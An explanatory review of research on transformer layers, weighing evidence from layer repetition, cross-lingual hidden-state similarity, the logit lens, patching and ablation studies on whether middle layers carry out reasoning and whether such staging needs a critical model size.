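With two passes, each pass produces the average of the block's input and output. In the example, *g*(0) = 4, so the first pass gives 2, the average of 0 and 4. Then *g*(2) = 5, so the second pass gives 3.5, the average of 2 and 5. The block has run twice, but the result is close to 4, the value that later layers normally receive. The paper's preferred recipe also mixes in the ordinary output from a single pass, which keeps the state even closer to that value.

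Running a block many times can overshoot. Four plain passes through a block in a 0.6-billion-parameter model cut its average score by 10.2 points. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Three plain passes lowered accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of ambiguous pronouns, for every block tested. Averaging the states from successive passes raised accuracy from 68.75% to 69.53% for the best block, a gain within the 1.3-point error.

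Overshooting seems to matter much less with two passes, the number Ng uses. In one comparison by Chen and colleagues on Qwen3-1.7B, plain repetition gained 0.51 points and the damped version gained 0.55. Damping may prevent the damage from further passes without being the reason a second pass helps.

Chen and colleagues also varied how many layers they repeated in the same 28-layer model, using two damped passes and averaging the results over 16 tests.

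| Layers run twice | Number of layers | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | +0.18 |
| 13–14 | 2 | +0.06 |
| 13–15 | 3 | +0.21 |
| 12–15 | 4 | +0.55 |
| 11–16 | 6 | −0.82 |
| 8–19 | 12 | −0.63 |
| 0–27 | 28 | −27.73 |

An indivisible circuit in layers 12 to 15 would produce a pattern like this. Repeating part of it would help little, repeating all of it would help more, and repeating too many other layers with it would hurt. However, all the changes except the one in the last row are below one point, and Chen and colleagues warn that their 16 tests can't be trusted for differences that small. On those tests, repeating layers 7 to 10 raised the score by 0.92 points, more than repeating layers 12 to 15 did. But on MMLU, a broad exam with about 14,000 questions, repeating layers 7 to 10 lowered the score by 1.38 points, while repeating layers 12 to 15 raised it by 0.34.

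### The sizes side by side

The table lists the main comparisons. Percentages are relative to the unmodified score, and points are percentage points, so the two can't be compared directly.

| Source | Kind of work | Parameters | What runs again | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyal and colleagues | Academic | 70 million–1 billion | One early layer | +8.8% on average |
| Eyal and colleagues | Academic | 6.9 and 8 billion | First layer | +8.4% and +6.8% |
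| Chen and colleagues | Academic | 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion | Four middle layers, damped | +0.22, +0.55 and +0.85 points |
| Lys and colleagues | Academic | 2 and 9 billion | Middle block, averaged | +0.47 and +0.14 points |
| Panuganti | Independent researcher | 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion (Qwen2.5) | One block | +2.4, +0.4, +4.8 and −1.6 points |
| Austin's Nerdy Things | Hobbyist | 4 billion | Layer 21 | +11.9% |
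| *RYS on small language models* | Hobbyist | 0.6, 1.7, 8 and 32 billion | One block | All three scores up only at 32 billion |
| Ng | Hobbyist | 27 and 72 billion | One block | Mathematics and EQ both up |

The figures from Lys and colleagues are averages over six benchmarks for the two Gemma models. The researchers also tested Llama 3 8B, which lost an average of 0.08 points over five benchmarks.

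Most of the results in the table don't support a critical size. Small models also gain from repetition, and the gain grows with size in one study but shrinks in two others. The sources used different models, tests, blocks and numbers of passes, so combining their results into one curve would be misleading. Only comparisons within a row are very informative about the effect of size.

The best evidence for an effect of size comes from Chen and colleagues, who counted how many four-layer blocks helped when repeated. At least 6 of the 13 blocks they tested helped in Qwen3-0.6B (46%), compared with 9 of 17 in Qwen3-1.7B (53%) and 13 of 16 in Qwen3-4B (81%). But the first two models both have 28 layers, while the third has 36. Nearly tripling the parameter count without adding layers made little difference, so the jump to 81% may have more to do with depth. Four layers are also a smaller share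 of a deeper model.

Chen and colleagues believe that very small models lack the spare capacity in their middle layers that makes repetition safe. Most of the failures they found were in models with fewer than 3 billion parameters that had learned partly by imitating larger ones. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, lost 1.36 points on one knowledge test, but it gained 1.79 on a test of graduate-level science when layers 4 to 7 ran again. The effect of repetition therefore depends on the task even in a model this small.

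The largest model Chen and colleagues tested, Qwen3-30B-A3B, did not gain more than the small ones. It is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward networks, so only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters are active at a time. When layers 22 to 24 were run twice, it gained 1.14 points on common-sense questions and less than one point on most other tests, and lost 1.51 on a hard science test. These figures are more reliable than most in the paper because they chose these layers before seeing any scores. For the other models, the main text describes a single untuned recipe, but an appendix describes a search over blocks of layers, numbers of passes and other settings for each combination of model and test.

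Later work has found similarly modest effects. *Evolving Loop Programs* (2026) reran the damped loop on Qwen3-4B, raising accuracy from 63.81% to 65.04% on 4,145 questions. A more elaborate loop, which a language model had designed by trial and error, reached 65.48%. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, repeated nine layers of Qwen3-8B without any training. Accuracy went from 89.4% to 91.4% on school mathematics and from 76.0% to 76.6% on harder problems, and neither change was statistically significant.

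In *From Growing to Looping* (2026), repeating middle blocks consistently helped models that had gained layers during training. A model's response to repetition may therefore depend on how it acquired its layers as well as on its number of parameters.

### Does a gain locate reasoning?

Ng interprets the repeated layers as a circuit, so a second run gives the model another attempt at the problem. Chen and colleagues interpret the block as approximating a continuous process, which smaller steps approximate better. A simpler possibility is that repeating some layers does no harm, and sometimes improves the answer slightly, because their inputs and outputs are similar.

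Ng explains the heatmaps with something close to this last idea, arguing that a model can loop back through its middle layers because the states going in and coming out are similar enough. This is a good explanation of why the model doesn't break, but it doesn't show what the layers do. A layer that barely changes the hidden state could be repeated safely whether or not it does any reasoning.

Chen and colleagues' experiments count against the idea that the gains come from numerical refinement. In the toy example, following the continuous process exactly gives 3.15. Two damped steps give 3.5, which is closer than the original 4, and the midpoint method, a more accurate solver, gives 3.0, which is closer still. If accuracy were the source of the gains, better solvers should produce larger ones. But when Chen and colleagues tried three such solvers on Qwen3-1.7B, all did worse than plain damping,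 by 0.65 to 0.92 points, and slightly worse than the model with no repetition. This makes sense because the later layers were trained to use the output of a single pass, not the exact solution of the continuous process.

Tolerance can't be the whole explanation either. Lys and colleagues replaced the change caused by their loop with random noise of the same magnitude. Scores mostly stayed the same or fell slightly, whereas the real loop usually gave the Gemma models a small gain. An extra pass therefore seems to move the hidden state in a useful direction. The different zones for mathematics and EQ in Qwen3-4B are also hard to explain by tolerance alone, since a layer's inputs and outputs should be about as similar in one test as in the other. However, each test had 16 questions, so the difference between the maps needs confirmation.

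If layers A, B and C form a circuit that carries out successive steps of one operation, running A, B, C, A, B, C should help more than running A, A, B, B, C, C. Both sequences use every layer twice, but only the first repeats the operation as a whole. On Chen and colleagues' 16 tests, the second sequence did slightly better in Qwen3-1.7B, by 0.23 points, although this did not hold up on MMLU. They report that the two sequences give broadly similar results in ordinary models, which would be unexpected if the circuit were indivisible.

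Comparing whole-block repeats with single-layer repeats can reveal a difference. *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* (2026) reports that, in models trained with loops, extra passes through a whole block raised accuracy on longer reasoning problems by 8.7 points, while looping each layer in place raised it by only 0.8 to 1.7. Those layers had learned to work as a repeatable unit. A similar difference in a model trained without loops, especially if it grew with model size, would support Ng's claim.

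Another useful control would be a task that needs no reasoning, such as copying a word from the prompt or recalling a well-known fact. If repeating a block improves arithmetic but not copying or recall, the block probably does something specific to calculation. If all three improve, the extra pass is more likely to be making a general improvement to the hidden state. Chen and colleagues' results lean towards the general explanation. Their largest gains were on multiple-choice tests that require a lot of knowledge, and repetition also made two 4-billion-parameter models slightly better at predicting the last word of a passage.

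Even that improvement may only reflect a change in the model's confidence. It was measured by perplexity, which rises when a model gives low probability to the right word. Sukthanker and Cameron found that many loops lower perplexity only by making the model less confident overall, which helps when a model is overconfident. They corrected for this by adjusting the confidence of each version before comparing them. The EQ test might need a similar correction, because a model that exaggerates emotions could score better just by giving more moderate ratings.

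Ng and the blogger didn't include a control task without reasoning in any of their full sweeps, which tried every block. Running such a task on several sizes from the same model family would test whether there is a critical size much more directly than another search for the best block. If there is one, repeating the blocks that help with reasoning should also affect reading and copying in small models, but not in models above that size.

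## Do hidden states pass from surface form to shared meaning and back?

Comparing hidden states gives more direct evidence about stages than scoring models with repeated layers. If Ng's three stages exist, an English sentence and its Chinese translation should have different hidden states in the early layers, similar ones in the middle layers and different ones again in the late layers.

The differences in the first and last layers would appear in almost any model. The two sentences consist of different tokens, so they start from different embeddings, and their final hidden states usually have to produce different tokens too. Only the middle layers can show whether the model represents the two sentences similarly.

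### Cosine similarity

The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors *a* and *b*:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Here *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |*a*| is the length of *a*. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Evan Maunder, a reader of Ng's first post, ran one sentence through a model in English, Mandarin and Base64 and compared the hidden states at every layer. Ng describes the result in the second post on the dnhkng blog. The hidden states for the three versions became similar within the first few layers, stayed almost identical through the middle and separated again at the end. This pattern looks like Ng's three stages, but Maunder did not include a sentence with a different meaning for comparison.

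Ng compared hidden states for a fact about photosynthesis and a poetic line about the moon, each in English and Chinese, in Qwen3.5-27B, the 64-layer model from Ng's second round of layer repetition. All the pairs, including those that differed in both language and content, started with similarities between 0.4 and 0.6 and came close to 1 by about layer 5. Near-perfect similarity in the middle layers is therefore not a sign of shared meaning.

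The reason is that all the hidden states at a given layer have a large component in common, whatever the input. Suppose four unrelated sentences have these hidden states:

(10, 1, 0, 0, 0), (10, 0, 1, 0, 0), (10, 0, 0, 1, 0), (10, 0, 0, 0, 1)

The 10 is the component that all the sentences share, and the 1 is the component specific to each sentence. Any two sentences have a cosine similarity of 100/101, or about 0.99, although they have only the shared component in common.

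### Centring and its side effect

To remove the shared component, Ng centred the states by subtracting, at each layer, the average of all the states in the test before computing the similarities. In the example, the average is (10, ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), so the first state becomes (0, ¾, −¼, −¼, −¼). Its dot product with any of the others is −¼ and its squared length is ¾, which gives a similarity of −⅓. The subtraction alone lowers the similarity of all six pairs from 0.99 to −0.33, even though the sentences are as unrelated as before.

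This happens in any centred set, because the states must add up to zero. If *n* centred states all have length 1, then

0 = |sum of the states|² = *n* + 2 × (sum of the similarities of all pairs)

There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the average similarity is −1/(*n* − 1). For four states that is −⅓, so some pairs must have negative similarity.

The rule affects how to interpret Ng's four sentences. Of the six pairs they form, two share content, two share language and two share neither. If the states have equal length, the average similarities for the three kinds of pair must add up to −1 at every layer. When the same-content pairs become more similar, at least one of the other kinds must become less similar. Ng found that the same-language curves moved opposite to the same-content curves and inferred that the model was actively separating a sentence's content from its language, but centring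 four states would produce much of that opposition by itself.

It would not determine which kind of pair is more similar, though. Even in the raw values, from about layer 15 onwards, the English and Chinese versions of the poem were more similar to each other than the English poem was to the English fact. This is evidence that content affects similarity more than language does in those layers, though it comes from only four sentences.

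### Sixty-four sentences in eight languages

Ng repeated the test on a larger scale in *Do LLMs Break the Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis?*, a post named after the idea that a person's language shapes their thought. The test used eight sentences on topics such as cooking, law and medicine, each in eight languages. The resulting 64 versions form 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 pairs. These are the average similarities for Qwen3.5-27B.

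| Kind of pair | Pairs | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Same content, different language | 224 | 0.902 |
| Same language, different content | 224 | 0.891 |
| Both different | 1,568 | 0.829 |

The post describes these values as centred, but they must be raw. The average over all 2,016 pairs is 0.844, whereas 64 centred states of similar length would average about −1/63, or −0.016.

Pairs that share content average 0.073 higher than pairs that share nothing, and pairs that share a language average 0.062 higher. The gap between the two is small for a model that supposedly converts sentences into a meaning shared across languages. But the averages seem to cover all the layers, including the first and last ones, where language dominates, so they probably understate the effect of content relative to language in the middle. Ng also reduced the states at each layer to two dimensions and plotted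 them. The sentences clustered by language in the early layers, by topic in the middle and by language again at the end. The plots are better evidence than the averages, because a component common to all 64 sentences can't produce clusters by topic.

Ng estimated the boundaries between the stages by eye from the centred curves, and they differ between the two tests on the same model. With four sentences, reasoning ran from about layer 10 to layer 50 and decoding began around layer 55 (86% of the model's depth). With 64 sentences, reasoning ended and decoding began around layer 45 (70%). A boundary that shifts by ten layers with the choice of sentences suggests a gradual change between stages.

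MiniMax M2.5, GLM-4.7 and GPT-OSS-120B also showed this pattern. All three are larger than Qwen3.5-27B, so the test provides no evidence about models below a critical size.

### Reading the middle layers as words

The logit lens is a way to find out what a hidden state contains as well as what it resembles. A model normally applies its unembedding matrix *U* only after the last layer. The logit lens applies it early, to the state *h*(*k*) after layer *k*:

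probabilities at layer *k* = softmax(*U* *h*(*k*))

The result is the word the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) used the method on Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. One prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations and then a fifth French word, "fleur", for which the right continuation was 花 ("flower"). The researchers chose Chinese words that were single tokens and had single-token English equivalents, so they could follow the probability of both across layers.

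All three models went through the same sequence on this task and on another that required filling a gap in a Chinese sentence. In the first half of the layers, neither the English nor the Chinese word had noticeable probability, and the readout was close to uniform over the vocabulary. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply and then declined. The Chinese word's probability overtook it and rose steeply in the last five layers. When the task was just to repeat a Chinese word, the probabilities of the Chinese and English words rose together.

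Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers work with concepts that belong to no language but lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones. The logit lens can only represent a state as words, so its output is the nearest words, which are English. Wendler and colleagues prefer this explanation to the idea that the models translate into English, think, and translate back. Translation through English would not be surprising, since about 90% of Llama 2's training text was English and 0.13% was Chinese.

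The 7-billion-parameter model moved from concept to output language in the same order as the 70-billion-parameter model. If this order requires a minimum model size, that size is below 7 billion parameters.

The comparison also suggests how large models could look more clearly divided even if the division doesn't begin at a particular size. If the final switch to Chinese takes about five layers in every model, it occupies 16% of the 32-layer model and 6% of the 80-layer one. Ng noticed something similar in the four larger models, which had between 36 and 92 layers. Turning the internal state back into text seemed to take about 15 layers in each. If the stages at both ends stay the same length, a deeper model would have a longer middle.

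Later studies found much the same order elsewhere. *OpenSeal* (2026) followed two 7-billion-parameter models through training on a gap-filling task in Chinese. English was weak and unstable at layer 20, became dominant around layer 24, and gave way to Chinese in deeper layers. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) reports that the correct answer often appeared at an intermediate layer in a language other than the one required. In such cases the model represents the right concept before the right word, as one would expect if decoding comes last.

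However, as *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) cautions, the logit lens provides suggestive evidence, not causal evidence. Later layers may never use the information it reads, which is also a limitation of probes. The first half of Llama 2's layers, which looks blank through the lens, may hold content that isn't in the form of words.

Languages may also share more of a model's neurons as developers improve it. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* identifies neurons that are consistently active for particular languages and separates those shared by several languages from those specific to one. The shared neurons grew in both number and importance over successive stages of development. The increase appears gradual, and it may not be due to size alone, because newer models also differ from older ones in training data.

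### Transplanting a hidden state

Patching can supply the causal evidence. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) looked for passages that a model translated well in one language pair but badly in another, such as Hindi to English and Kashmiri to English, respectively. They then inserted the hidden state at the last token of the successful prompt into the failing run, one layer at a time.

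An inserted state could improve the translation by carrying the meaning of the passage, or only a general instruction such as "write English". To distinguish these, Qian and Scherrer also inserted states from successful translations of *other* passages, and an average over many passages. The state carries content specific to its passage if only the state from the same passage works, but not if the others work equally well.

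In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, inserted states had little effect before layer 15. By layer 16, they could switch the output to English, and a state from the wrong passage did this as well as one from the right passage. The right passage began to matter at layer 17, most clearly in a reading test with four answer options. Inserting the state from a language in which the model had answered correctly gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. With states from other questions, accuracy stayed near 25%, the level of guessing. The choice between two languages other than English came later, mostly at layers 22 to 24.

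Qian and Scherrer found the same order in two other models. The table shows the layer where each kind of information first had an effect and that layer's relative depth.

| Model | Layers | English by default | Content | Final language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 (47%) | 17 (50%) | 24 (71%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 (41%) | 14 (44%) | 24 (75%) |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 (56%) | 19 (59%) | 28 (88%) |

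So a model with 4 billion parameters already determines content and output language at different depths. Ng's critical size would have to be below 4 billion, or apply to something other than the order in which the model determines the two.

The results do not fully match Ng's account. Ng describes the middle layers as independent of language, but here a preference for English appears one layer before the content does. In Llama 3.1 8B, the change was also gradual, building up over layers 10 to 13. The last column is the least certain because it comes from pairs of closely related languages, such as Swedish and Norwegian Nynorsk. In Gemma, the inserted state changed the output language in at most 12% of those cases, compared with up to 44% for more distant pairs, such as Khmer and Chinese.

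The method also cannot show where the model computed the content, because Qian and Scherrer changed only the state at the last token. A sudden effect at layer 17 means only that the content had reached that position by then. Earlier layers could have computed it at other positions, and attention could then have moved it to the last token.

### Learning to read and write Javanese

If the outer layers handle reading and writing, a model should be able to learn a new language by changing only those layers. Salim, Ku and Pao (2026), in *Positional Cognitive Specialization*, tested this by training Llama 2 7B on Javanese and Sundanese, two languages of Indonesia. They used 52,000 translated instructions and updated only some of the layers.

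For translation *into* the new language, training the last ten of the 32 layers was enough for high accuracy, while training the first ten brought no gain. For translation *from* the new language, training the early layers quickly brought performance close to that of a fully trained model. Training the late layers made almost no difference until the trained region extended almost to the first layer.

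Salim and colleagues trained the embeddings along with the early layers and the unembedding matrix along with the late ones, so some of the contrast could come from those matrices and not from the layers next to them. Another of their experiments helps address this. They trained eight layers, four nearer the front and four nearer the back, and moved both groups inwards step by step. Training the outermost eight came close to full training on word translation. Training the eight in the centre, layers 12 to 19, left the model about as bad as it was without any training.

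Across the tests, training only the outer quarter of the layers performed within 2% to 3% of training all of them. This is good evidence that languages share the middle layers, because those layers were frozen and had to process Javanese without any adjustment. The retrained early layers must have put Javanese into a form that the middle layers could already use.

The experiment shows where a model can learn to read and write a new language, which may not be exactly where it reads and writes languages it already knows. Still, it separates reading from writing in a 7-billion-parameter model through intervention rather than correlation. It doesn't locate reasoning, as the tests covered translation, sentiment and primary-school language questions. Salim and colleagues leave to future work whether the middle layers matter more for mathematics or reasoning.

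### The case for a single entangled code

Saldaña Ulloa (2026) takes the opposite view in *Reading Without a Reader*, arguing that decoder-only models merge reading and writing into one entangled code. In humans, by contrast, brain damage can destroy the ability to read while leaving writing intact, or the reverse, so the two abilities depend on partly separate systems.

The measurement compares the embedding matrix at the start of the model, which stands for reading, with the unembedding matrix at the end, which stands for writing. Each matrix gives every token in the vocabulary a position in space. Saldaña Ulloa measures how similar the two overall layouts are, how well one fits the other after the best possible rotation, and how many of each token's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both. The fit after rotation gives two numbers and the other two measures give one each. The entanglement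 index is the average of these four numbers.

The index runs from 0, for two unrelated random matrices, to 1, for identical ones. Some models, such as GPT-2, use a single matrix for both reading and writing, so they score 1 by construction. Six Pythia models with separate matrices, from 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters, scored between 0.23 and 0.35, so reading and writing in this sense are related but far from identical. The scores showed no clear trend with model size (rank correlation 0.37, *p* = 0.49).

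In the 160-million-parameter model, the similarity of the two layouts rose from almost zero to 0.49 early in training and then fell to 0.21, mostly because the unembedding matrix changed. Reading and writing codes can therefore become more distinct during training without any change in model size.

All of this is consistent with ordered stages, because the index doesn't measure the layers. GPT-2 would score 1 even if its layers divided perfectly into encoding, reasoning and decoding, since the score depends only on the matrix used at the model's input and output. The index therefore can't show whether layers divide into stages only above a critical model size, or at every size.

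Saldaña Ulloa also tried to show that the two abilities fail together in practice, but withdrew all three attempts. The first counted a model as comprehending a word if it ranked the right form above a wrong one, and as producing the word if it generated the right form. But to generate a one-token word, a model must rank it above every other token, including the wrong form, so these definitions made production without comprehension impossible.

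Another test removed parts of a model to check whether its comprehension and production scores fell together. They did, with rank correlations between 0.22 and 0.48. However, both scores included the probability of the right word, and changes in that probability explained 96% of the variation in production damage and 57% in comprehension damage. Without this shared term, the correlation fell to 0.13 and was barely distinguishable from chance.

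The remaining attempt compared hidden states in models that have a separate encoder and decoder. The encoder and decoder states differed just as much when Saldaña Ulloa scrambled the words of each sentence, so the measure reflected something other than language.

The withdrawn tests are more useful here than the index because they show how easily two abilities can appear entangled when their scores overlap. The same problem affects any claim that small models are entangled. Scrambling the words is also useful, as a control that Ng's similarity tests lack.

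### Shared meaning without reasoning

That control matters because translations share the meanings of individual words as well as the meaning of the whole sentence. All eight of Ng's science sentences contain words for light, energy and glucose. A model that combined the meanings of these words without representing how they relate could still group the sentences by topic. Comparing "the dog bit the man" with "the man bit the dog" in several languages would show whether the middle layers also represent the relations between words.

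Even a full representation of a sentence's meaning would not amount to reasoning. A bilingual dictionary that gives "flower" and 花 the same entry number has a code shared between languages, but it does no reasoning. Ng's sentence about photosynthesis also contains no problem to solve. Ng concedes part of this, noting that the test shows models classify meaning the same way across languages but does not directly show that they reason the same way.

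The reading test by Qian and Scherrer comes closer because the model had to choose an answer, but it shows only when the answer reached the last token, not which layers computed it. Evidence for Ng's middle stage has to come from problems with an intermediate result that the text never mentions, like the spider in the question about webs. If that result appears in the same middle layers for English and Chinese questions, and changing it there changes the answer, those layers do more than store a shared meaning.

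## Which layers does reasoning depend on?

Comparing hidden states can show what the middle layers represent, but not which abilities depend on them. To find out, researchers remove, skip or rearrange layers and check what gets worse. They agree that the first and last layers behave differently from the rest, but different studies place reasoning anywhere from the middle of the stack to its last few layers.

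### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, either deleted one layer or swapped two neighbouring layers in eight GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models typically kept 72% to 95% of their accuracy at predicting the next token.

Deleting or moving the first layer ruined every model's performance, regardless of size, and in some models swapping the last two layers was just as harmful. Swapping two middle layers did less damage than deleting one, so some middle layers can apparently work in either order. One of Ng's readers, hashmap, had noticed something similar when running repeated layers in reverse.

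Lad and colleagues then looked for signs of what happens at each depth in 16 models from five families. They proposed four stages.

| Stage | Proposed function | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins tokens into words and names | Attention concentrates on the nearest tokens, and some heads link the pieces of a split word |
| Feature engineering | Builds up meaning from context | A probe for word senses does best in the middle layers, where the logit lens still shows no clear next word |
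| Prediction ensembling | Turns meaning into candidates for the next token | From about the midpoint, neurons that make particular tokens more likely become common, and the readout narrows |
| Residual sharpening | Removes unlikely candidates | Near the end, neurons that make particular tokens less likely take over, and feed-forward networks add longer vectors |

The 16 models included GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters and 12 layers), Pythia 410M and Qwen2.5-0.5B. The pattern was broadly the same in all of them, which extends the result from BERT to small models that generate text. How clearly the stages stand out can also vary between models of the same size. Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 both have 1.3 billion parameters and 24 layers, but Phi-1 has fewer of the neurons that promote particular tokens, and its readout approaches the final prediction more slowly.

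None of the four stages is called reasoning. Lad and colleagues ran most of their tests on a million tokens of ordinary text, where predicting the next word rarely takes several steps, so a layer that seems dispensable in these tests could still be essential for a hard problem.

Lad and colleagues also ran each layer in a block of five twice in a row. In the later half of the stack, this made the models more confident in their predictions. Repeating layers at 80% to 90% of the depth also improved scores on standard tests. They attribute the higher scores to sharper predictions rather than extra reasoning, which is another reason not to infer from such gains that a layer does reasoning.

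### Removing a layer during mathematics

Nepal and colleagues zeroed one layer at a time while models wrote out solutions to mathematics problems. In Llama 3.1 8B, the critical layers were 15 and 18 out of 32, close to the middle. In Qwen2.5-7B, the critical layer was 23 out of 28, 82% of the way through the model.

Nepal and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether later training changes which layers matter. They compared four versions of each model: the base model, one tuned to follow instructions, one trained on a stronger model's solutions, and one trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The same layers were critical in all four. Initial training on text therefore seems to determine which layers mathematics depends on, and later training leaves this largely unchanged.

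Two sample answers suggest what the critical layers do. The models were asked how many hours it takes to read 120 pages at 8 pages per 20 minutes. Without layer 23, Qwen correctly calculated a speed of 0.4 pages per minute and divided 120 by it, but gave the result as 2,400 minutes instead of 300. It then converted 2,400 minutes into 30 hours instead of 40. Without layer 15, Llama calculated 20/8 as 4 and 480/60 as 96.

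Both models chose sensible steps but got the arithmetic wrong. If these answers are typical, the critical layers are needed more for calculation than for planning a solution. A model that can no longer divide may still be able to reason, even though most people would count both calculation and planning as mathematical reasoning.

Removing a layer reduced accuracy far more in mathematics than on factual questions, but this could be partly because mathematics answers are longer. Suppose that removing one layer spoils 2% of a model's steps, removing another spoils 10%, and the model never corrects a mistake. Accuracy would be 98% and 90% on questions that take one step, but 0.98¹⁰ = 82% and 0.9¹⁰ = 35% on problems that take ten. The second layer would seem critical for mathematics but not for factual questions, even though removing it spoils the same share of steps in both.

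A fairer comparison would use questions with equally short answers. "How many legs does a spider have?" and "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" both have one-word answers, but only the second requires the model to work out that the animal is a spider. A layer that matters much more for the second question would be a better candidate for a reasoning layer.

Nepal and colleagues also grouped the hidden states of the tokens in a long prompt at each layer, and compared these groups with those after the first layer. In mathematics, the groups changed most around layers 13 to 18 in Llama and 20 to 25 in Qwen, which include the critical layers. The researchers suggest that in these layers the models start to relate different kinds of tokens, such as numbers and operators. They used only one prompt for each task, and call the analysis exploratory.

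### Skipping a layer while the model reads

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, measured how much skipping one layer changes the work of later ones. Suppose a later layer normally adds the vector Δ to the residual stream, and adds Δ′ after the skip. The disturbance is

|Δ − Δ′| / |Δ|

A value of 0 means that the later layer's contribution did not change, and a value of 1 means that the change was as large as the layer's normal contribution.

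In one version of the experiment, Zhang and colleagues skipped the layer throughout. In another, they skipped it only while the model processed the prompt, not while it wrote the answer. Skipping the layer could then affect the answer only by changing the representations of the prompt's tokens, which later tokens attend to.

In both versions, skipping middle layers tended to cause the largest disturbances. The middle layers therefore do some of their important work while the model reads the problem, before it writes any of the solution. They can matter for a task because they help the model understand the question. This doesn't contradict Ng, whose encoding stage is a range of layers rather than a period of time.

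The comparison somewhat favours the middle layers, because the last layers have few layers after them to disturb. It also doesn't include a task that requires no reasoning, such as copying a sentence, where the middle layers might cause just as much disturbance.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a more specific test. The sequences "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" share the pattern ABBA but no words. The researchers used one set of words to train a probe to recognise such patterns from what a layer adds to the residual stream, then tested it on the other set. It did best in the middle layers, where a similar probe was worse at identifying the words themselves. The pattern depends only on how the words relate to each other, so this result is better evidence of abstraction than Ng's with translated sentences, which also share the meanings of individual words.

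### Synergy and redundancy

Information is synergistic when two sources provide it only in combination. For example, a staircase light may have a switch at the top and another at the bottom, and flipping either one changes the light. You need to know the positions of both switches to know whether the light is on. Information is redundant when each source provides all of it alone. If two people look at the light and each phone you to say whether it's on, you learn nothing new from the second call.

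The general rule for two sources *X*₁ and *X*₂ and a target *Y* is

total information about *Y* = redundant + unique to *X*₁ + unique to *X*₂ + synergistic

If the light is equally likely to be on or off, learning its state gives 1 bit of information. Each switch alone gives 0 bits about that state and the two together give 1, so the synergy is 1 bit. Each phone call alone gives 1 bit and the two together still give 1, so the redundancy is 1 bit.

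In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to pairs of attention heads. They recorded the length of each head's output vector at each token while a model wrote 100 tokens. They then estimated how much information a pair's two lengths at one token provide about its lengths at the next, and how much of this information stayed synergistic or redundant.

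In Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, attention heads in the middle layers were mostly synergistic, while those in the early and late layers were mostly redundant. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the middle part a synergistic core. In Pythia 1B, the pattern was absent at the start of training and appeared gradually, which shows that it is learned and that a model with a billion parameters can develop it.

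To test whether the core matters, the researchers added noise to a quarter of the heads and measured accuracy on mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the most synergistic heads and least when it was in the most redundant ones. They also used reinforcement learning to train only half of the heads in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Training the more synergistic half improved the model's mathematics more than training the redundant half or a random half. With supervised training, in which the model imitates worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

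These results show that the synergistic heads are important, but not that reasoning depends only on them. If two heads carry the same information, removing one should do little harm, even if the model uses that information to reason. The random heads used for comparison also came from all layers, so the effect of synergy can't be separated from the effect of depth. Comparing synergistic heads with other heads in the same layers would separate the two.

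The core isn't specific to reasoning either. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues averaged over prompts that ranged from correcting a sentence to writing a comforting dialogue. Their measure also reduces each head's output to a single number and leaves out the feed-forward networks.

Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of measure in Gemma 3 12B and found the same order. Removing synergistic heads lowered accuracy most, removing random heads lowered it less, and removing redundant heads had the least effect. Their measurements came from only ten mathematics problems. When they applied the measure to feed-forward networks alone, the scores changed gradually with depth. A distinct middle region appeared only when they included attention.

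### Studies that place reasoning later

In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) report that Qwen2.5-7B recalls facts mainly in layers 0 to 6 and makes inferences in layers 17 to 27, the last 11 of its 28 layers. They used 30 recall questions, such as what the capital of France is, and 30 reasoning questions. Some of the reasoning questions were puzzles about the grammar of little-known languages. Others asked, for example, which continent Paris is in if Paris is the capital of France and France is in Europe.

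Fartale and colleagues identified the layers, heads and neurons most associated with recall and with reasoning, then disabled them. Disabling the recall components lowered recall by 15% and reasoning by 2%. Disabling the reasoning components lowered reasoning by 14% and recall by 3%. Each intervention harmed one ability much more than the other, which suggests that the two functions are partly separate. But each task had only 30 questions, so the larger drops amount to four or five questions.

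The evidence for a division by depth is much weaker. Fartale and colleagues found that only layers 1, 2 and 18 were consistently specialised for reasoning across different subsets of the questions. Fifteen layers were consistently specialised for recall, including layers 17, 19 and 25, which are in the supposed reasoning region. Layer 23, which Nepal and colleagues found critical for mathematics in the same model, was in neither group.

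Studies of arithmetic also suggest that reasoning depends on late layers. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) gave GPT-NeoX-20B, a 44-layer model, prompts such as "Please calculate 306 + 136 =". They used a technique they call early decoding, which applies the logit lens in each layer after attention and again after the feed-forward network. Every answer was a single token, so the model had to find it in one pass.

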